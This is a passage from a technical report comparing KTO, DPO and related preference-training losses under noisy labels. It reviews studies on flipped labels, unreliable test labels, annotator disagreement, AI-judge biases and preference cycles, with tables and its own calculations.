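A direct test would flip the same labels for KTO and DPO and compare how much each declines. Such a test is hard to find. Four studies use DPO, cDPO and rDPO along with other losses that also need pairs. Xu and colleagues compared FA-DPO with these three, ROPO and SimPO (a pairwise loss without a reference model). *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which proposes a pair of collaborating reward models and flips up to 40% of labels, also includes ROPO. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) adds IPO, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* adds PLC-DPO. A flip test of KTO or BCO may exist elsewhere, but neither loss is among the usual baselines.

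Cho and colleagues came closest to testing KTO on noisy labels. On unaltered UltraFeedback data, they compared their method with a version of KTO that they call KTO-Pair, but they left KTO-Pair out of their tables for flipped labels. The figures below are win rates against DPO, averaged here over seven sets of test prompts, so 50 means level with DPO.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
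|---|---|---|---|
| KTO-Pair | 49.0 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| rDPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

KTO-Pair clearly beat DPO only on Phi-2. The two Qwen results are indistinguishable from a tie. When Cho and colleagues retrained DPO with different random seeds, its win rate against a fixed DPO model varied with a standard deviation of about 3 points on the larger test sets. ROPO, which also discounts labels that the model contradicts but keeps the pairs, did better than KTO-Pair on all three models. But ROPO also filters the data and adds new responses, so its lead does not show that keeping the pairs is better.

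If the original UltraFeedback labels were noisy enough for KTO's tolerance of noise to give it an advantage, that advantage should have appeared on the Qwen models too, but it did not. KTO may still have an advantage at higher noise rates, and the omitted rows could have shown whether it does.

### Programs labelled by unreliable tests

Without artificially flipped labels, the next best evidence comes from labels that are unreliable to begin with. In *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the programming model Starcoder2-15B-Instruct labeled its own training data. It wrote several programs and several tests for each task, and the labels came from running the programs on the tests. Because the tests could also be wrong, a faulty program could pass and a correct one could fail.

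To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues checked the programs with tests from a much larger model. With a simple baseline labelling, 45.1% of the chosen programs and 23.1% of the rejected ones were correct. In 26.2% of pairs, the chosen program was correct and the rejected one was faulty. The table also covers their improved selection method, and its other entries are this report's own calculations from these three figures.

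| Share of pairs | Baseline labels | Improved selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen correct, rejected faulty | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Both correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Both faulty | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Chosen faulty, rejected correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The baseline labels are mostly uninformative as comparisons but seldom wrong, because only 4.2% of pairs are in the reverse order. They are much less accurate as binary labels. About 55% of the programs marked desirable are faulty and 23% of those marked undesirable are correct, so 39% of all the labels are wrong. Nearly all of these errors come from pairs in which both programs are correct or both are faulty, so marking one desirable and the other undesirable mislabels one of them.

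The improved method, DSTC, chooses the program that passes the most tests and pairs it with the hardest test it passes. For the rejected response, it pairs an easy test with the weakest program that fails it. It then attaches each test to its program, with a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test. A "desirable" label is now true of the combined text even if the test is poor, because the program passes that test.

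| Score (%) | HumanEval | Full BigCodeBench, detailed prompts | Full BigCodeBench, short instructions | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.0 | 45.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| DPO, baseline labels | 70.1 | 46.6 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| KTO, baseline labels | 62.8 | 46.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| DPO, DSTC | 74.4 | 47.5 | 37.9 | 49.2 |
| KTO, DSTC | 73.8 | 47.1 | 38.9 | 49.3 |

KTO did as well as DPO with the better labels but worse with the poorer ones, which is the opposite of what the usual advice predicts. KTO's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell by 9 points. It would have stayed near its starting value if KTO had ignored the bad labels.

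The evidence is still thin. The gap between KTO and DPO on HumanEval is 12 problems, from a single training run. KTO also scored lower on a stricter version of HumanEval, but that version uses the same problems with more tests. On the two full BigCodeBench sets, KTO and DPO tied.

The result also does not contradict the theory of symmetric losses. If the two kinds of label are equally common, the percentages imply that 34% of correct programs and 42% of faulty ones are mislabelled. Both rates are below half, so loss-neutral KTO should still favour correct programs on average. But only 32% of the clean gradient remains for correct programs and 17% for faulty ones (also an original calculation). Random variation or unrelated features of the programs can easily obscure such a weak signal. DPO avoids most of this problem by comparing the two programs directly.

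### Better and worse rejected responses

UltraFeedback has a milder version of the same fault. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dataset's rejected responses are sometimes as good as the chosen ones. Each prompt has four responses, and the standard procedure uses the best as the chosen response and a random one of the others as the rejected response. Rao and colleagues instead had the model create each rejected response by rewriting the chosen one to include a factual mistake, a flaw in logic or an invented claim. Another model found logical errors in 11,249 of the original rejected responses and 45,815 of the rewrites.

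They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each loss and averaged its scores on seven measures of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness.

| | DPO | KTO | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rejected responses | 64.8 | 65.7 | 0.9 |
| Rejected responses with added errors | 69.4 | 70.2 | 0.8 |

The untrained model scored 64.3. Making the rejected responses reliably worse raised DPO's score by 4.6 points and KTO's by 4.5, so KTO's lead barely changed. Rao and colleagues interpret the table as a sign that noisy data affects DPO more and that KTO is less sensitive to the quality of its examples, but in that case KTO's lead should have shrunk with the better data. The lead is also under one point and comes from a single random seed, so it may be chance.

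KTO also lowered some scores when trained on the original data. It improved the 7-billion-parameter model's truthfulness but reduced its BIG-Bench Hard score from 67.5 to 59.4, and it reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter version's average score from 49.1 to 48.1. Rao and colleagues do not give DPO's results for these cases.

### Reward models that judge one response at a time

Research on reward models has compared paired and unpaired training with controlled noise. The unpaired alternative to Bradley-Terry training splits each pair, labels one response a winner and the other a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's score serves as the reward. KTO needs the same split, but standard classifiers use a logarithmic loss, so the closest language model method is BCO.

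*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compared the two approaches in over 12,000 training runs across six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. The simulated annotators make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. If two responses differ in true reward by Δ, the annotator picks the better one with probability σ(aΔ), where a is the annotator's ability. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an annotator with a = 1 is right about 67% of the time, and one with a = 2 about 78%.

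Bradley-Terry training worked better with high-quality labels, while the classifiers were more robust as annotation errors increased. This result is the best experimental evidence that unpaired training itself can help with noise, because the result does not depend on a bounded loss. The experiment also used more realistic noise than uniform flips.

The paper's theory does not explain why this happens. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, whereas Bradley-Terry training also tries to get the probability of each preference right, which may be harder. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the annotators' choices also orders the true rewards correctly in most cases. But the theorem assumes that annotators are right at least 90% of the time on nearly every pair, so it hardly applies to the noisy settings in which the classifiers did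 well.

These results may not apply to KTO or BCO. Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on fixed text embeddings, whereas KTO trains the language model itself and compares it with a reference model. In the UltraFeedback ablation, splitting the pairs while keeping a logarithmic loss gained only 0.3 points over DPO. Both findings could hold if UltraFeedback has too few label errors for splitting to matter, or if splitting helps only reward models.

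Like KTO, a classifier also learns how often a response wins, so it can misjudge responses that face unusually strong or weak opponents.

### Learning rate, β and the number of examples

The comparisons of KTO and DPO used different training settings, and none of them tuned both losses over the same range of values.

| Comparison | Learning rate | β for DPO | β for KTO | Better loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
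| KTO paper, UltraFeedback | DPO's default for both | 0.1 | 0.1 | KTO |
| DSTC, baseline labels | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both | 0.2 | 0.3 | DPO |
| SeaPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated | 0.1 | KTO, slightly |

KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues' own comparison used a low rate, which put KTO at a disadvantage, but KTO still outperformed DPO. The DSTC comparison also used a low rate, which might explain why KTO learned less from the data, but not why its HumanEval score fell well below its starting point. SeaPO used the higher rate that suits KTO, which may account for KTO's small lead.

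Using the same β does not make the losses comparable. DPO's margin m is the difference between two rewards, while KTO's s is the difference between one reward and the reference point z0. If the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses move equally far from z0 in opposite directions, m is twice s. At equal β, the input to DPO's loss is then twice as large as the input to KTO's, so DPO's loss flattens sooner on pairs the model has learned.

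Splitting pairs also changes the number of updates. In the KTO paper, a batch contains 32 pairs for DPO but 32 single responses for KTO, so KTO makes twice as many updates in one pass over the same data. This seems to matter little on UltraFeedback, because the KTO version with one response per pair makes as many updates as DPO and still scores 3.6 points higher on average. In the DSTC experiment, KTO's batches were twice as large as DPO's, which makes the number of updates equal if the data contain as many desirable responses as undesirable ones.

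Converting the data to binary labels may be the largest confound. In all three comparisons, KTO learned from labels derived from pairwise preferences or test results, and some of those labels were false when KTO received them. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that a better conversion than theirs would improve the results. Data from users who rated single responses would avoid the problem, but DPO could not train on it, so the two losses could not be compared.

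A cleaner experiment would train DPO, the pairwise sigmoid, BCO and KTO on the same pairs, flip the labels of whole pairs before splitting them into single examples for BCO and KTO, and tune the learning rate and β separately for each loss. Comparing DPO with the pairwise sigmoid, and BCO with KTO, would then measure the effect of the shape of the loss curve.

### How the claim spread

Ethayarajh and colleagues state the claim more confidently later in the KTO paper. When discussing Proposition 4.1, they present noise tolerance as a benefit in some cases, with underfitting as the risk. A page later, when advising readers on which loss to choose, they write that contradictory feedback in public datasets "explains why KTO was able to match or exceed DPO performance".

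Later papers were even less cautious. Rao and colleagues describe KTO as less sensitive to sample quality and choose it as their main training method. They cite the original DPO paper for the claim that DPO is more susceptible to noisy data, but that paper predates KTO and so cannot compare the two. The 2026 paper on translating Han-Nom manuscripts also recommends KTO for noisy responses.

Researchers who specialize in noisy preferences describe KTO differently. Cho and colleagues say it changes the format of the training data and group it with methods that do not directly address flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends rDPO for noisy labels and suggests that a noise rate between 5% and 20% covers most human annotation. That advice is at least based on experiments with flipped labels, although rDPO's results ranged from full recovery on film reviews to no improvement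 over DPO on requests for help.

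## How noisy comparisons and yes/no labels are in practice

A loss that tolerates bad labels can still produce a worse model if its data contain more of them. Suppose 10% of comparisons and 25% of yes/no labels are wrong, with the errors spread at random. A symmetric loss keeps 80% of the clean gradient on the comparisons but only 50% on the yes/no labels. The gap can be larger in practice. In the experiment with programs labelled by unreliable tests, only 4% of the baseline pairs were reversed, but 39% of the binary labels made from them were wrong.

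### How often annotators disagree

Most preference datasets give one label per pair, which hides any disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people looked at both responses and scored each from 1 to 5. A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people compare answers from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and let them label a pair "equal".

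| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | Pairs with diverging preferences | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B answers | 4 | One annotator's agreement with the majority of the other three | 62.7% |

These figures measure disagreement between annotators, not error rates. If four annotators each made independent mistakes on 12% of pairs, at least one would differ from the others on about 40% of pairs (this report's calculation, ignoring ties). For HelpSteer2, an error rate of 5% to 9% would be enough to produce the observed disagreement.

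The agreement score of 62.7% includes half credit when only one side answers "equal". Random labels in the same proportions would score about 55%, so these annotators did only a little better than chance. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, since one model wrote all the responses.

Agreement also depends on whether the question is objective or subjective. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large dataset for training reward models. In its agreement analysis, labels from people alone scored 81% on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, while labels from AI alone scored 75% and 63%.

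### Carelessness or sincere disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, and the table lists the most common ones.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
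| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements over which response is better come from individual taste rather than mistakes. In one example, people disagreed over whether they preferred a 356-word or a 53-word response to a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

The table alone is weak support for that conclusion. The causes are inferred from the text, and almost any two responses differ in length or formatting, so a careless click would often look like a reasoned choice. The strength of the preferences is better evidence. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, which hesitation between two nearly equal responses would not produce.

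Another approach is to check whether people agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of repeated ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

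Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain this, because people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves. They sorted 44 contradictions over identical content by cause and attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to failures such as careless reading. These causes are less certain than the contradictions themselves because the sorting relied heavily on content. For example, erratic scores for a greeting counted as having no opinion, although a careless annotator would also score erratically.

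The errors also skewed toward lower harm ratings. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The lower ratings may be because random answers average about 50, which is low for prompts that most people consider very harmful. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not remove this skew.

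Conflicting criteria can make labels look noisy even when nobody is careless or inconsistent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, study comparisons of AI-generated images. People care about an image's beauty, its detail and how well it matches the prompt, but the datasets record only an overall winner. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog in a red hat. Image A is beautiful but has no hat, and image B is dull but has one. If someone sincerely prefers B, training on that label also teaches the model to avoid A's beauty, which other labels reward.

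Liu and colleagues prove that preference labels produce conflicting gradients when one output is more beautiful and the other more accurate, and they describe the result as severe label noise. Their method, Semi-DPO, trains first on consistent pairs and then uses the model to relabel the rest. This improved alignment with human preferences in their tests. But relabelling replaces the annotator's trade-off between beauty and accuracy with the model's, and the annotator may not have been wrong. Binary labels would not help, because marking the more beautiful output as undesirable penalizes its beauty too.

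### The same responses in both formats

Bansal and colleagues also collected a rating from 1 to 7 for each response, independently of the comparisons, and checked whether the higher-rated response won the comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, also rated and compared responses.

| | People (500 comparisons) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 41% | 42% |
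| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues summarize this as 60% inconsistency, but most of the inconsistent cases involve ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% of the time for the AI judge.

The change of format may not be the main reason human ratings and comparisons contradicted each other. With half credit for a single tie, the ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, almost the same as the 62.7% agreement between annotators who all made comparisons. A second round of comparisons might therefore have contradicted the first about as often as the ratings did.

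Neither ratings nor comparisons were clearly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one.

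The ratings can also be used to roughly estimate the damage from splitting pairs for KTO. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, the middle of the scale. If every pair had a winner, splitting would mark half of all responses as undesirable, and people had rated at least three fifths of those above the middle (an original calculation).

Ratings from 1 to 7 are only a stand-in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels that suit KTO. No published study seems to have measured how often people's yes/no labels contradict comparisons of the same responses.

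### Personal thresholds

Comparisons avoid a problem with yes/no labels caused by people having different standards. Suppose two responses deserve 5.5 and 5 out of 7. Half of users approve only of responses that deserve at least 6, and the other half approve of anything above 4. Each response then gets a thumbs-up from half of the users who see it, so even unlimited labels cannot show which is better. Yet all of these users might choose the better response in a direct comparison.

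Raters use scales differently. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people often gave a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5% of responses. Strictness may also vary with the topic. If people who ask about programming approve less readily than people who ask for poems, KTO's training data will contain more undesirable labels for code than for poems of equal quality. DPO does not have this problem because the same rater judges both responses in a pair, and both answer the same prompt.

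### Position and style

A weakness of comparisons is that a judge may choose based on an irrelevant difference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four AI judges. They had another model rewrite the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts, then counted how often the judge switched its preference to the rewritten response. In a second test, the judges saw two responses that followed the formatting instructions equally well, so the right answer was a tie.

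| AI judge | Preference changed: single scores | Preference changed: comparisons | Correct ties: single scores | Correct ties: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 33% | 85% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9% | 38% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 38% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9% | 32% | 88% | 7% |

Scoring responses one at a time was far more stable. Stability alone doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a judge that gave every response a 6 would be perfectly stable but report only ties. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested both methods on pairs in which one response followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke some of them. When the worse response sounded assertive, single scores still identified the better one, while comparisons became much less accurate. Breaking a formatting rule is an obvious fault, however. When the differences are subtler,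 single scores may often tie and so give no information about which response is better.

Judges can also favour a response because it comes first or second. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three AI models' answers to each instruction in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. On over 96% of instructions, the verdict on at least one of the three pairs depended on the order. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent.

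These results favour single-response judgements from AI judges, but not necessarily KTO, because how judges see the responses is a separate choice from the kind of data the loss needs. If a developer collects comparisons and splits them into yes/no labels for KTO, the labels keep the style and position biases of the comparisons and gain conversion errors. A developer can also score responses singly and build pairs from the scores for DPO.

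### How often judgements form cycles

Researchers usually measure cycles by having a judge compare every pair in a set of n responses. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a shortcut for counting them. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats both of the others. A response i that wins s_i comparisons does this in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triples. Summing over all responses gives the number of triples without a cycle, and subtracting that sum from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic ones.

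A judge who tosses a coin for every comparison produces a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic. A better baseline is a judge who knows the true order but reverses each comparison with probability ε. A cycle then appears if only the comparison of the best response with the worst is wrong, or if only that one is right:

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

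A random flip rate of 20% therefore produces cycles in 16% of triples, and a rate of 40% produces them in 24%. The last column of the next table uses this formula to convert measured cycle rates into equivalent flip rates (an original calculation).

| Judge | Material | Triples with a cycle | Equivalent flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, combined votes | Search results | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to AlpacaEval prompts | 4.0–8.5% | 4–9% |
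| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to AlpacaEval prompts | 20.9–22.9% | 30–35% |
| Four AI models | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% | 1–4% |
| JEV, an AI decision model | 80 responses in a political science study | 0.8% | 1% |

The human rate comes from *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) and covers only triples without ties. When ties were included, 25% of triples broke transitivity. People may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still notice one between A and C. The two GPT rates come from Xu and colleagues, the summary rates come from Gupta and Kumar's *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), and the JEV rate comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026).

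Cycle rates from different counting methods are not directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers. It treats a triple as untestable when two of its comparisons already rule out a cycle, and a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in half of the remaining triples.

Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive judgements of UltraFeedback's responses in 7.6% of samples with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 10.8% with Llama-3-8B. But the usual training version of UltraFeedback has only one pair per prompt, chosen using numerical scores, so it contains no cycles within a prompt, and such cycles cannot explain KTO's lead on that dataset.

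The equivalent flip rates in the table, except GPT-3.5-Turbo's, are well below the 20% and 40% common in flipping experiments. But counting cycles cannot detect a consistent bias, as Pokharel and colleagues point out. A judge who always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, however often that response is worse, so the low rates do not show that the other judges are right more than 90% of the time.

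Cycles are most common when responses are close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 8.5% when the three models that wrote the answers performed about equally well, and 4.0% when there were clear gaps between them. Position bias also contributes, but Xu and colleagues found some cycles even where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts did not depend on the order of the answers. Gupta and Kumar found that cycles were concentrated in a minority of documents, and that in one of them 30% of all triples were cyclic. A few mistakes can create many cycles. For example, if a judge ranks eight summaries consistently but reverses the comparison of the best with the worst, six triples become cyclic.

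Researchers disagree about whether cycles are only noise around a single ranking. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) attributes most cycles to noise because removing them from AI preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning in its experiments. But removing cycles could help whatever their cause, because a model that gives each response a single reward cannot fit them.

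Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the noise explanation more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model's choices come from a single noisy ranking, with A above B and B above C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. They asked seven AI models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each comparison with different wordings and in both orders. Violations of this pattern were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

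The effect varied greatly. The average excess shortfall in probability was 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings that are each consistent but can together produce a cycle, as voters' rankings do in a Condorcet cycle. They did not test chatbot responses, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to preference data.

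### Why uniform flips are a poor stand-in

Real errors are more common on hard pairs than on easy ones, whereas uniform flips affect both equally. *JEV versus LLMs* reports on 27,367 pairs that JEV judged in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 37% of the pairs about which JEV was least certain and on none of those about which it was most certain. Overall, 9% of verdicts changed, and the least certain fifth of the pairs accounted for 84% of the changes (calculated from the published counts), compared with the 20% expected from uniform flips. Human judgements show a similar pattern. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with contradictory ratings and comparisons were closer in quality, and that annotators disagreed about them more.

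Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a test on HealthBench, in which judges check medical answers against written criteria. When one version of JEV gave a wrong verdict, three language models made the same mistake in 56% of their verdicts. The rate would have been 28% if their errors had been independent.

Shared mistakes limit the value of collecting more votes. If three judges each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A symmetric loss also doesn't help on the kinds of pairs where most judges are wrong.

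Sun, Shen and Ton's simulated annotators are more realistic because they err mostly on pairs of similar quality, but they do not tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as real annotators do. The FA-DPO experiment includes shared mistakes, but they are more severe than most real biases.

For a more natural test using existing labels, researchers could train a model with each loss on the choices of one randomly selected MultiPref annotator per pair, then test it on new pairs where all four annotators agree. The training labels would contain carelessness, bias and disagreement in their natural proportions. The test would still not detect any bias that all four annotators share.
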